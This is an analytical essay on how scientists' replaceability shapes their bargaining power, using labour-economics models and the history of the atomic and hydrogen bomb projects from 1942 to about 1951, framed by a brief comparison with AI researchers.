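# Replaceability and the bargaining power of scientists, from nuclear weapons to AI

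## How being hard to replace gives staff a say

Scientists and engineers who build a powerful technology for a government or company seldom own it and rarely have a formal right to decide what happens to it. They may still influence the decision if losing them would hurt the project. The question of how much influence they have goes back at least to 1942, when the United States was gathering physicists to build an atomic bomb. It has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers. One argument holds that nuclear weapons scientists lost their influence once their knowledge spread and new laboratories trained successors, and that AI researchers may lose theirs sooner because AI is beginning to do AI research. Two rival views are that scientists never had such power over weapons, and that experts keep some forms of it even when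 successors are available.

An employer pays for the work, owns the result and can usually hire someone else. The simplest reason for it to listen to staff anyway is that refusing them would sometimes harm it more than giving way. *Leverage* here means the ability of staff to change an employer's decision for that reason. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers have a lot of power individually because there "aren't enough researchers to go around". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens its analysis of how AI staff had influenced their employers with that remark. It uses a definition from labour economics, under which a party has bargaining power if it can impose losses on the other side when they fail to agree, and if it can avoid or absorb its own. People tend to forget the second condition. A physicist's departure might badly harm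 a laboratory, but the physicist may be in no position to leave if no other laboratory in the country could employ them.

Staff can bargain over pay, over the conduct of the research (which problems they work on, what they may publish, what precautions the laboratory takes), or over use. A *say over use* is influence on whether, when and for what purpose a finished technology is deployed. Staff who are hard to replace can win high pay without gaining any say over use, partly because an employer usually loses far less by giving a raise than by giving up a weapon or a large customer. An employer facing a serious threat from staff will also make the smallest concession that keeps them working, so staff who object to a use but would stay for double the salary will get the salary. Belfield rightly treats the high pay of AI specialists as a sign of their bargaining power, but pay alone cannot show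 whether the same employers would have dropped a project to keep them.

### The cost of a walkout

Suppose a group of staff says that it will leave unless the employer gives up a certain use. Let *p* be the chance that the group really goes, *d* the *replacement delay* (the time the project loses until others do the group's work as well, in months), *V* the value of a month to the employer, and *C* the cost of conceding. The employer's expected loss from refusing is the product of the first three, and the threat works if

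*p* × *d* × *V* > *C*.

In an invented example, a group of staff has an even chance of leaving (*p* = 0.5), which would delay the work by six months, and each month of delay would lose the employer $200 million (*V*). The expected loss is 0.5 × 6 × $200 million = $600 million, so a sensible employer would concede if doing so cost $500 million (*C*). If the employer has trained successors who can cut the delay to 0.75 months, the expected loss falls to $75 million and the employer refuses, even though the original staff are as skilled as before and just as willing to leave. With the other numbers unchanged, the employer would refuse whenever successors could keep the delay under five months.

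*Replaceability* is how quickly and cheaply an employer can restore the work of people who leave. It affects the staff's bargaining power through *d*. Replaceability depends as much on who else is available as on the talent of those who leave. Students in training, a second laboratory with a similar staff, and an AI system that takes over part of the research all shorten the delay.

Even when nobody can replace the staff, a threat to leave can fail because of the other terms. *V* is high in a war or a commercial race and low when the employer can wait. *C* may also be too high for the threat to work. If the use in question is worth $2 billion to the employer, even a certain departure (*p* = 1), at a cost of $1.2 billion, won't change its decision. This is one way to state the view that weapons scientists never had leverage over use. Even if they had been irreplaceable, a government that thought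 its survival was at stake would have accepted the delay from losing them rather than give up the use.

If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss drops to $480 million and the first threat fails. The relevant *p* is the employer's estimate. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) follow the strategist Thomas Schelling in holding that an opponent can dismiss an ultimatum unless carrying it out would serve the person who makes it. Scientists who love the work, or who think a worse group will finish it first, have trouble meeting that condition.

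### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the staff as one person, but each employee decides separately whether to leave. If a hundred people share a task, the departure of any one of them may delay the project by only a few days, because colleagues cover. Anyone who leaves bears the full personal loss, while the effect on the project depends on what the other ninety-nine do. All of them might therefore stay, even if they would all prefer a joint walkout to silence. Belfield lists commitment to collective action among five factors that decide how staff fare against management. The others are the nature of the product, the structure of bargaining, the technology of production (which covers how hard replacements are to find), and general economic conditions. He notes that few technology workers belong to unions and that non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say in public,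 even after they quit. He also suspects that a larger profession, whose members have not all met at the same small conferences, would be less united. If so, growth in the number of trained people hurts staff by lowering *p* as well as shortening *d*.

Staff can withhold only work they have not yet done. A finished design stays with the employer when its designers leave, and by then withholding another month of work may do little to influence the decision they care about. Yet the intended use often becomes definite only near the end. How much leverage staff still have at that point depends on the product. A finished bomb can sit in a stockpile, at least for a while, but Belfield points out that corporate software generally needs continuing maintenance, so management cannot easily outlast a dispute with only a few staff.

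Employers can also punish staff by dismissing organisers, suing over confidentiality, or letting it be known that a person is hard to work with. A state can withdraw a security clearance, which shuts the person out of a whole line of work. This lowers *p* in the formula because fewer people will leave, and an employer with enough ways to punish staff may never find out what *d* is.

Finally, experts may change a decision by persuasion, without threatening anything. Belfield also views AI staff as an *epistemic community*, political science's term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should follow. His historical example is the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who contributed to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Such a group persuades most easily when the issue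 is uncertain and prominent, when its members can reach the people who decide, and when they join the debate before its terms are settled. Persuasion does not require a replacement delay. An official persuaded by an adviser no longer sees the change of course as a concession, which amounts to lowering *C*. This influence is limited because officials can choose which advisers to believe.

Scientists' prestige also influences the public, so a firm that depends on consumers' goodwill, such as Google, has more to fear from a well-publicised resignation than Palantir, a data-analysis company that serves large clients. Replacing the scientist quickly can limit any delay, but it does not undo the damage to the firm's reputation.

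### Outside options

So far the employer either gives way or does not. Bargaining theory asks the more general question of how two parties divide what they can gain by working together, and it makes the alternatives on each side explicit. John Nash proposed the standard answer in 1950. Let *x* be what the employer gets from an agreement and *y* what the staff get, and let *a* and *b* be what each would get with no agreement, a pair of values that economists call the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the product

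(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*)

as large as possible. When the thing at stake is a sum of money *S* that the parties can split freely, this comes down to a simple rule: each side receives what it would have had anyway, plus half of whatever is left over. The staff get *b* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2.

An *outside option* is a person's or employer's best alternative if the two fail to agree. Many applications of Nash's formula use the outside options as *a* and *b*. In another invented example, a project is worth $1,000 million with its present staff, the employer could get $400 million from it without them, and the staff could earn $200 million elsewhere. That leaves $400 million to split equally, so the staff get $400 million in total and the employer gets $600 million. If successors raise the employer's outside option to $700 million, only $100 million is left to split, and the staff get $250 million.

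Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this use of outside options naive. When they modelled bargaining as a strategic process, an outside option affected the deal only if a bargainer would do better by taking it. This prediction performed well against the conventional one in their experiment. Two equally patient parties who exchange offers in quick succession would split the $1,000 million evenly, and alternatives of $400 million and $200 million would make no difference, because neither beats $500 million. If the employer's alternative were instead worth $700 million, the employer would get $700 million and the staff $300 million. On this account, an employer can spend years training successors with no visible effect on what its staff obtain, until its alternative is worth more than its share under the deal. After that, every further improvement in the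 alternative reduces the staff's share. Staff might therefore lose their leverage suddenly, and the fact that they have kept it so far would be poor evidence that it is safe.

When nobody has a good alternative, impatience sets the split. In the model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein survey, when offers follow each other quickly, each side's share equals the other side's discount rate (the rate at which a delayed dollar loses value for it) divided by the sum of the two rates. If the discount rate is 30 percent a year for an employer in a race and 10 percent for the staff, the staff get three quarters. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the risk of talks breaking down can replace impatience in the model, and that in both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes slight.

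These results concern a sum that the parties can divide finely, but a decision about use is often yes or no. The precise prediction depends on that fine division. If the players can split a dollar only into whole cents and are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium. I would not use such models to estimate a number for a dispute over a weapon, but they do indicate that staff gain from an impatient employer and from good jobs elsewhere. Staff lose the second advantage in a *monopsony*, a market in which one employer, or very few, buys their kind of labour.

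### What happens when a specialist disappears

The replacement delay is hard to measure because people who quit or lose their jobs differ from those who stay, and firms that lose people are often already in trouble. Studying unexpected deaths avoids much of this problem. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to find 33,983 full-time workers under 65 who died between 1980 and 2007 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. All worked in firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. The economists matched each with a living worker of the same age, sex, education group and pay band in a firm of the same size, then compared what happened to the two firms.

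A year later, the firms that had lost someone were short about a third of a worker relative to the comparison firms, which also lose people through ordinary turnover. The gap was about an eighth of a worker in the second year and indistinguishable from zero after that. Pay for the remaining staff rose by about 0.6 percent in the first year and stayed detectably higher into the third, when the headcount gap was no longer detectable. This fits the idea that newcomers take time to become full substitutes.

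The economists inferred the cost of replacing a worker from these movements in pay and hiring. Their main estimates were between 1.5 and 2.8 years of salary, falling to 65 percent of one year's salary if part of the rise in pay reflects longer hours. Estimates from surveys of firms are usually about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues attribute the gap partly to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey, because training budgets do not record the time it takes to acquire. The estimated cost was about twice as high in thin labour markets, where few people nearby do the same job. This result is the closest to a weapons physicist's situation, but the underlying differences in pay between thin and thick markets were not statistically significant.

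When a manager or a worker in a highly skilled or specialised occupation died, the pay of people in other occupations at the firm tended to fall. Losing a specialist can reduce the bargaining power of colleagues whose work depended on that person, even as it increases that of colleagues who could do the same job.

The typical worker in this sample had an apprenticeship and earned about €32,000 a year. Replacing such a worker costs less than €90,000 even at the top of the range. An employer might give a raise to avoid that cost, but would have little reason to abandon a product.

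*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines how the sudden death of an elite scientist affects coauthors' output. Azoulay and colleagues identified 10,349 elite American life scientists by their funding, citations, patents and honours, and found that 112 had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors at medical schools with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died. The coauthors' output, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal, fell by about 8 percent, or about 5 percent excluding papers written with the dead scientist, and did not recover. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost about 12 percent. Neither working at the same institution as the dead scientist nor that scientist's connections to grant committees made a detectable difference.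 Azoulay and colleagues conclude, on what they admit is circumstantial evidence, that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

So some scientists are irreplaceable, in the sense that nobody fills the gap for their colleagues, but it is less clear whether that gives them leverage. The loss in collaborators' output became statistically significant only three to four years after the star's death. An employer with a deadline in eighteen months would barely have noticed it, and *d* × *V* counts only the delay the employer cares about. But most of these collaborators had no current project with the star, and the study leaves out the star's own unfinished work, which an employer would miss immediately.

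Both studies also measure the loss of one person at a time, while a threat to leave over how the work is used normally involves a group. Jäger and colleagues excluded firms with more than one death in the same year. When one member of a team goes, the others cover the work and teach the newcomer. A group that walks out together includes many of the people who would have done the teaching, so replacing them could take much longer than any single death suggests. The German estimates weakly support this, since the cost of each extra hire rises slightly as a firm hires more. Jäger and colleagues also mention that a worker who leaves for a rival, unlike one who dies, may recruit former colleagues to follow.

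## 1942–1949: scarce physicists in the war and the departures after it

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, became a top wartime priority in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of it. By June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, most of them building or running factories. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Scientific work took up about 8 percent of the budget, but the project could not have hired many more scientists with a bigger one. Radar and other war projects needed the same people, and Ord thinks that no country could have added many elite scientists between the discovery of fission in December 1938 and the end of the war. If scarcity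 alone gave scientists a say in how the bomb was used, these physicists should have had one.

A few scientists were much harder to replace than the rest. The plutonium bomb needed *implosion*, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium inward fast enough to keep it from fizzling. Ord judges that the method probably would not have worked in time without three experts, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Reactor design depended on equally few people. In July 1939 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard each realised that a reactor should not mix its uranium evenly with the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Within days Szilard had found the best arrangement, a lattice of uranium spheres. German physicists did not try a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures until 1943,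 when spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then worked out the lattice almost at once. Rivals could go years without the idea but needed only a hint to catch up, so Szilard had little left to withhold once his colleagues knew it.

Germany is an example of how losing such scientists could weaken a state. Ord counts ten physicists and four chemists, all past or future Nobel laureates, who emigrated shortly after Hitler took power, along with half of the German nuclear physicists whose work the literature had cited before 1933. Two exiles in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the first technical description of a practical atomic weapon in 1940. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, and Ord suggests that a shortage of exceptional scientists was the main thing that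 might have prevented Germany from building one. The progress of the physicists who stayed weakens this explanation, since by April 1942 they had shown that a test reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they never made the case for a large programme, and the government never committed to one.

The émigrés' absence gave them no influence in Germany, however much it harmed the country. Max Planck, Germany's most eminent physicist, personally warned Hitler in 1933 about the expulsions' effect on science, but they continued. Nobody knew then that nuclear physics would matter in a war, so the government could not foresee what it stood to lose.

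### One threat that seems to have worked

Szilard once threatened the American government and got what he wanted. Before the Army took over the research, he and Fermi were waiting for money for their reactor experiments. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to the White House, warning that without the funds Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. The money arrived soon afterwards. This does not prove that the threat worked, but Szilard had a strong bargaining position because publication might have helped Germany, he could carry out the threat alone, and the government's uranium committee had so far authorised only $6,000.

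He won money for research, but in 1941 President Roosevelt reserved the question of using a bomb for himself and a small group of officials. Two of them, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been scientists but by then ran the government's wartime research. Ord recounts that Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. The scientists could also no longer realistically threaten to publish, since the project's papers carried a warning about the Espionage Act.

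### Chicago in the summer of 1945

The strongest objections to bombing Japan came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where Szilard was chief physicist. Its staff achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942, and then developed the reactors that would make plutonium. But the chemical company DuPont built and ran the production plant at Hanford, in Washington State, whose first large reactor started in September 1944, and Los Alamos designed the bomb. Once they had finished their own tasks, some of the Chicago scientists began to consider what nuclear weapons would mean for the future, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). They had time to think about how the bomb would be used because the project no longer urgently needed them. If the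 whole laboratory had walked out in June 1945, the first bombs would probably have been ready on the same day.

Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago work, briefed the staff on June 2, 1945, about the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the intense activity that followed to this briefing. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, finished its report nine days later. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. They estimated that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. They also argued that only an international agreement could prevent an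 arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required.

Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States might still use it on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The group also argued that if international control was hopeless, an arms race would start when the bomb became public, so the United States should delay revealing the bomb until it could produce the weapon in quantity.

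The committee attached no conditions to its suggestions, and its members wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. Even so, a military censor later rewrote their warning against leaving the decision "to military tacticians alone" and inked out at least one whole sentence elsewhere.

The report reached the Interim Committee's scientific panel, which consisted of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They considered various demonstrations and concluded that none was likely to end the war. The Interim Committee agreed on June 21, according to an account from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Officials could thus reject the advice of one group of eminent scientists by taking that of another. The Army could spare some of the panel's members far less easily than it could spare Franck's committee.

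Szilard next tried a petition. His first version, dated July 3, asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but he withheld it to write one that more people would sign. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), a letter he copied to colleagues at other sites, he explained that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), allowed the bombs to be used if the United States first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed it. According to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*, neither President Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

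Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the scientists. Section chiefs showed five options to their staff one at a time, and each person put the number of the preferred option in an envelope (Daniels 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). About 150 of some 250 scientists took part, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). The first option, to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, got 23 votes. The most popular, with 69, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Most voters wanted some restraint, but they disagreed about how much, and a vote for a "military demonstration" could cover very different plans.

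The petition's 70 signers were also a mixed group. They included Eugene Wigner, a leading reactor physicist, and the laboratory's assistant director, but 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. Two were soldiers assigned to the project, who could not have resigned. After the war, officials drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they had left. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these job titles, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, and Ord writes that Groves had many signers fired. The dates alone cannot show retaliation, because many people left the project after the war for their own reasons. But the classification does show that someone in the administration had considered which protesters were important.

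### Powerless, or unwilling to use their power?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these events, in a report on Szilard, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and other scientists of the project, that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), an essay from the same research, gives an example. In the spring of 1945 Szilard travelled to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard warned of an arms race and proposed that scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to Truman, and recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

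Bohr's example supports the thesis better, because he had fame, access and a well-prepared case, and nobody could dismiss him as a crank. He wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before its use, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. By Ord's account, he persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, and Roosevelt sent him to persuade Winston Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand. Roosevelt then dropped his apparent support, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to put Bohr under surveillance.

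As a claim about wartime persuasion, the thesis fits the record on using the bomb but fits the rest of the record less well. Scientists had earlier persuaded the American government to build the bomb. Ord credits the breakthrough largely to Lawrence and to Mark Oliphant, an Australian who flew over from Britain to find out why the Americans were ignoring British results. Palladium instead credits the official British report, which Bush would not act on until it came through the proper channels. On either account, people outside the top group changed a major decision. The word "reliably" makes the thesis consistent with such cases, but it also weakens the thesis, because advisers can matter a great deal without succeeding every time.

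The attempts by Szilard and Bohr to change the government's course in 1944 and 1945 also don't test whether physicists had leverage, because neither man threatened that work would stop. Palladium says that Szilard had "no leverage" and attributes this to his failure to organise his colleagues, who would sign petitions but did not back him strongly. The physicists as a group may still have had leverage that they never used.

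The best moment for a strike would have been late 1944 at Los Alamos, when implosion was unsolved and the Army badly wanted a bomb before the war ended. But the uranium bomb did not need implosion. It used a much simpler design, in which an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium into another. By the end of the war the factories were producing enough uranium for one such bomb every two months. Had the implosion experts refused to work, the Army would have lost the Nagasaki bomb and the plutonium bombs due to follow at ten-day intervals, but it would still have had the Hiroshima bomb. The project had pursued both designs in case one did not work. In bargaining theory terms, the uranium bomb was the Army's outside option, and a strike would have had to stop that work too.

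The government would also have given up a great deal by conceding. American leaders hoped the bomb would spare them an invasion of Japan, and Szilard remembered Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A smaller demand, such as a formal hearing for the scientists before any use of the bomb, might have been much easier to grant, and it is the most plausible thing a united group could have won in 1944.

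But the scientists were not a united group. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. This fear explains why they joined better than it explains why they stayed. Byers (2002) notes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that the fear was already fading in 1943, while many on the project were starting to fear a postwar arms race instead. Yet Los Alamos worked faster as Germany approached defeat. Only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left the project on grounds of conscience, in late 1944.

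Some of the scientists who feared an arms race thought using the bomb might help prevent one. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* quotes a January 1944 letter in which Szilard told Bush that strong international control would be hard to achieve unless the public had seen what the weapon could do. Teller made a similar argument in July 1945. Others wanted the war to end. Secrecy limited contact between the sites, Groves had Szilard watched and considered imprisoning him, and only about three months separated Germany's surrender from Hiroshima. In the formula *p* × *d* × *V*, the chance of a collective departure (*p*) was close to zero throughout. By the time the Chicago scientists objected together, the delay they could cause (*d*) was also close to zero.

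Scientists plausibly had unused leverage at Los Alamos in 1944, though the uranium bomb limited it, but not at Chicago in 1945. We can't know whether Groves would have bargained, because no one forced him to decide.

### The physicists go home

When the war ended, the scientists lost their main reason to stay. Groves had expected them to scatter and take their knowledge with them, so he had commissioned a public account of the project, the Smyth Report, which came out on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. By releasing much of the science, the Army could make clear what remained secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. The scientists were free to leave, but they could not legally take the most valuable part of what they knew to another employer.

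Many of the senior people at Los Alamos returned to universities within months. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945. His successor, Norris Bradbury, was a physicist who had worked there as a naval officer. He agreed to serve for six months and stayed until 1970. He had to persuade people to stay and recruit others before Congress had settled who would own the laboratory or what it was for. He offered them continued research and the task of turning hurried wartime designs into dependable weapons.

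The departures probably delayed the weapons programme. The two bombs the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 were of the wartime implosion type, and the laboratory did not test new designs until the spring of 1948, almost three years after the war ended. That gap is only a rough upper bound on the delay from replacing the scientists who left, because uncertainty about the laboratory's future would have slowed even a full staff and the government was in less of a hurry. The United States had no nuclear rival until 1949, so each lost month mattered far less than it had in 1944.

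Those who left also made no demands as a condition of staying. They went home to teach, often training the physicists who would later replace them, and the government kept the designs and the factories. Ord reports estimates from shortly after the war that the existing plants could supply ten to twelve plutonium bombs a year. Departures on this scale could slow the development of better bombs, but they did not affect whether the president could use the bombs he already had.

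### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists had more success with Congress. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, backed by the War Department, to create a commission to run atomic energy. The bill let serving military officers sit on the commission, and it set heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from the project's laboratories formed associations to oppose it, joined them into a national federation, and took their case to newspapers and legislators. Szilard campaigned hard in Washington. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946. According to Palladium, Groves was so angry that he suspected Szilard of having written it.

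Scarcity is a poor explanation for the scientists' influence on the May–Johnson bill. They did not strike, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who would have been very hard to replace, at first supported the bill. Most of the pressure against it came from younger and less famous staff. The departures may have helped these opponents indirectly, because legislators who saw physicists leaving could believe that strict military control would drive away more. That would be a form of leverage, although it is hard to separate from ordinary argument.

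Prestige helped the scientists get a hearing, because after Hiroshima reporters and senators wanted to meet people who understood the bomb. But Bohr and Franck had been just as distinguished before Hiroshima, and famous physicists opposed the Act's supporters at the start. The larger change was that the scientists could now argue in public, before a legislature that had not yet made up its mind. In June 1945 a handful of officials had been deciding in secret, on terms they had set themselves. The new conditions were close to those under which Belfield expects a community of experts to persuade.

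Public persuasion, drawing mainly on the scientists' prestige, therefore seems the best explanation. Persuasion was also easier than in 1945 because the government gave up little by accepting civilian control. The state kept the weapons, the laboratories and severe penalties for passing on secrets. Under the Act, a civilian commission ran the programme, but the president decided how many weapons to deliver to the armed forces and for what purpose. The scientists had helped to choose who would manage their work, but they had gained no say over how the weapons were used.

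The scientists' larger aim, international control of nuclear weapons, failed. A Wilson Center working paper describes Oppenheimer's extensive contributions to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan needed the agreement of the Soviet government, which the American scientists' public campaign could not reach. In January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the weapons programme from the Army. The Atomic Energy Act gave the AEC a panel of scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (GAC), which Oppenheimer chaired. In October 1949 the GAC advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

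## 1949–1954: the hydrogen bomb decision and the search for people to build it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American experts had estimated it would need four or five years. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, most officials and members of Congress still reacted as if the test were a great surprise. Many had forgotten the estimate or had never known it.

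The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted the United States to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose light nuclei would release energy by fusing together. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, with no obvious limit except what an aircraft could carry. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's commissioners, took up the proposal, and the AEC asked the GAC whether to begin an all-out effort.

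### The advisers' case

Eight of the GAC's nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, 1949, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) told the AEC that no member would endorse developing the Super as a high priority. The committee still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, it urged the AEC to study how to expand production of bomb material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons. It also supported the booster, an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its power.

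The members' technical objection was that nobody knew whether the Super would work. It would almost certainly need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that had to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether a design was sound. They also could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. Still, they thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Having given that estimate, they could hardly ask the president to reject the Super as impractical.

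They set out their moral objections in two annexes. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wrote that the Super would devastate 20 to 100 times the area that an atomic bomb could, that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it "should never be produced". They held to this even if the Soviet Union built one, because they thought the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought existing instruments could very probably detect a test by a country that broke such a pledge.

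*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed work on the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949.

### The advocates' case and Truman's order

Teller doubted that American scientists could prevent the hydrogen bomb. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, he and Lawrence came to represent the view that nobody could control nuclear weapons except in a completely open world, and that the arms race would continue until the political conflict behind it ended. If so, the United States would gain nothing by setting an example.

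Politicians put more weight on what would happen if the Soviet Union alone had the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Atomic Energy Act, told President Truman that this would be a catastrophe, whereas an American lead offered at least a chance of deterrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also considered a Soviet monopoly intolerable. In November Strauss urged Truman to order the AEC to proceed as fast as it could. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, opposed the Super and described Lawrence and his allies as "drooling at the prospect" (quoted in Hacker 1993, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*).

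Truman asked three officials for a recommendation. Lilienthal supported the GAC, while Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson wanted to step up the work. Secretary of State Dean Acheson sided with Johnson. Acheson rejected a policy of "maintenance of ignorance or the reliance on perpetual goodwill", according to Physics and History's *How did Livermore get involved anyway?* On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The mild wording understated a large change, because Los Alamos then expanded its thermonuclear work to full scale.

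Every official scientific adviser present had opposed a high-priority programme, but the government went ahead with it three months later. The advisers had better access than the Chicago scientists of 1945, and they also had time and the support of a majority of the AEC's commissioners. But they gave advice without threatening to withhold any work. As in 1945, the government could turn to other distinguished physicists. The two groups disagreed mostly about how the Soviets would behave, a question on which physicists had no special authority.

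Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, shared the GAC's misgivings but accepted this last point. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, he called the committee's report a prayer for some way out of the dilemma (Bethe, 1989). He thought the decision was too large for scientists or even the AEC to make.

### Who would do the work

Truman could not order physicists to join the hydrogen bomb programme he had approved. Los Alamos was short of staff in February 1950. Its Theoretical Division, which worked out the physics of new designs, had shrunk from more than 30 scientists to eight in 1946 as people left after the war, and had grown back only to 22 by the start of 1950.

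Teller had begun recruiting before the GAC met. On October 10, 1949, he gave Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, a list of 28 scientists to approach. Fermi's name came first, but most of the others were still working on their doctorates. In March 1950 Teller appealed to the whole profession in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, "Back to the Laboratories". He asked physicists to work on hydrogen bombs, which he said would not build themselves, but argued that the public and its representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build and use them.

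Few established physicists joined the hydrogen bomb project. Kenneth Ford, who joined as a graduate student, names only three senior full-time recruits in an essay for the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015): Edward Teller, John Wheeler of Princeton and Lothar Nordheim of Duke University. Most physicists older than Ford had done war work. Some thought the hydrogen bomb odious, but others thought it unimportant, preferred teaching and research, or felt they had done their share. Fewer people therefore refused on principle than one would infer from the empty posts.

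Fermi was one of those who refused. Teller recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that Fermi said he would not work on the bomb, hoped it would fail, and thought everyone, including the Soviets, would be happier if it did. He nevertheless became a part-time consultant, and in the summer of 1950 he helped show that the existing design had a fundamental flaw, which someone who hoped the bomb would fail could do with a fairly clear conscience.

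Wheeler was in Europe on a fellowship when Teller telephoned, and he hesitated. According to *Physics and History*, he made up his mind after Niels Bohr asked him over breakfast whether he imagined Europe would be free of Soviet control without the Western atomic bomb. Wheeler went to Los Alamos with a few young associates, including Ford, who was 24. In 1951 he moved his group to Princeton as Project Matterhorn B (for "bomb"). Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, attributes the move to the difficulty of attracting leading scientists to New Mexico, while Ford mentions professional and personal reasons.

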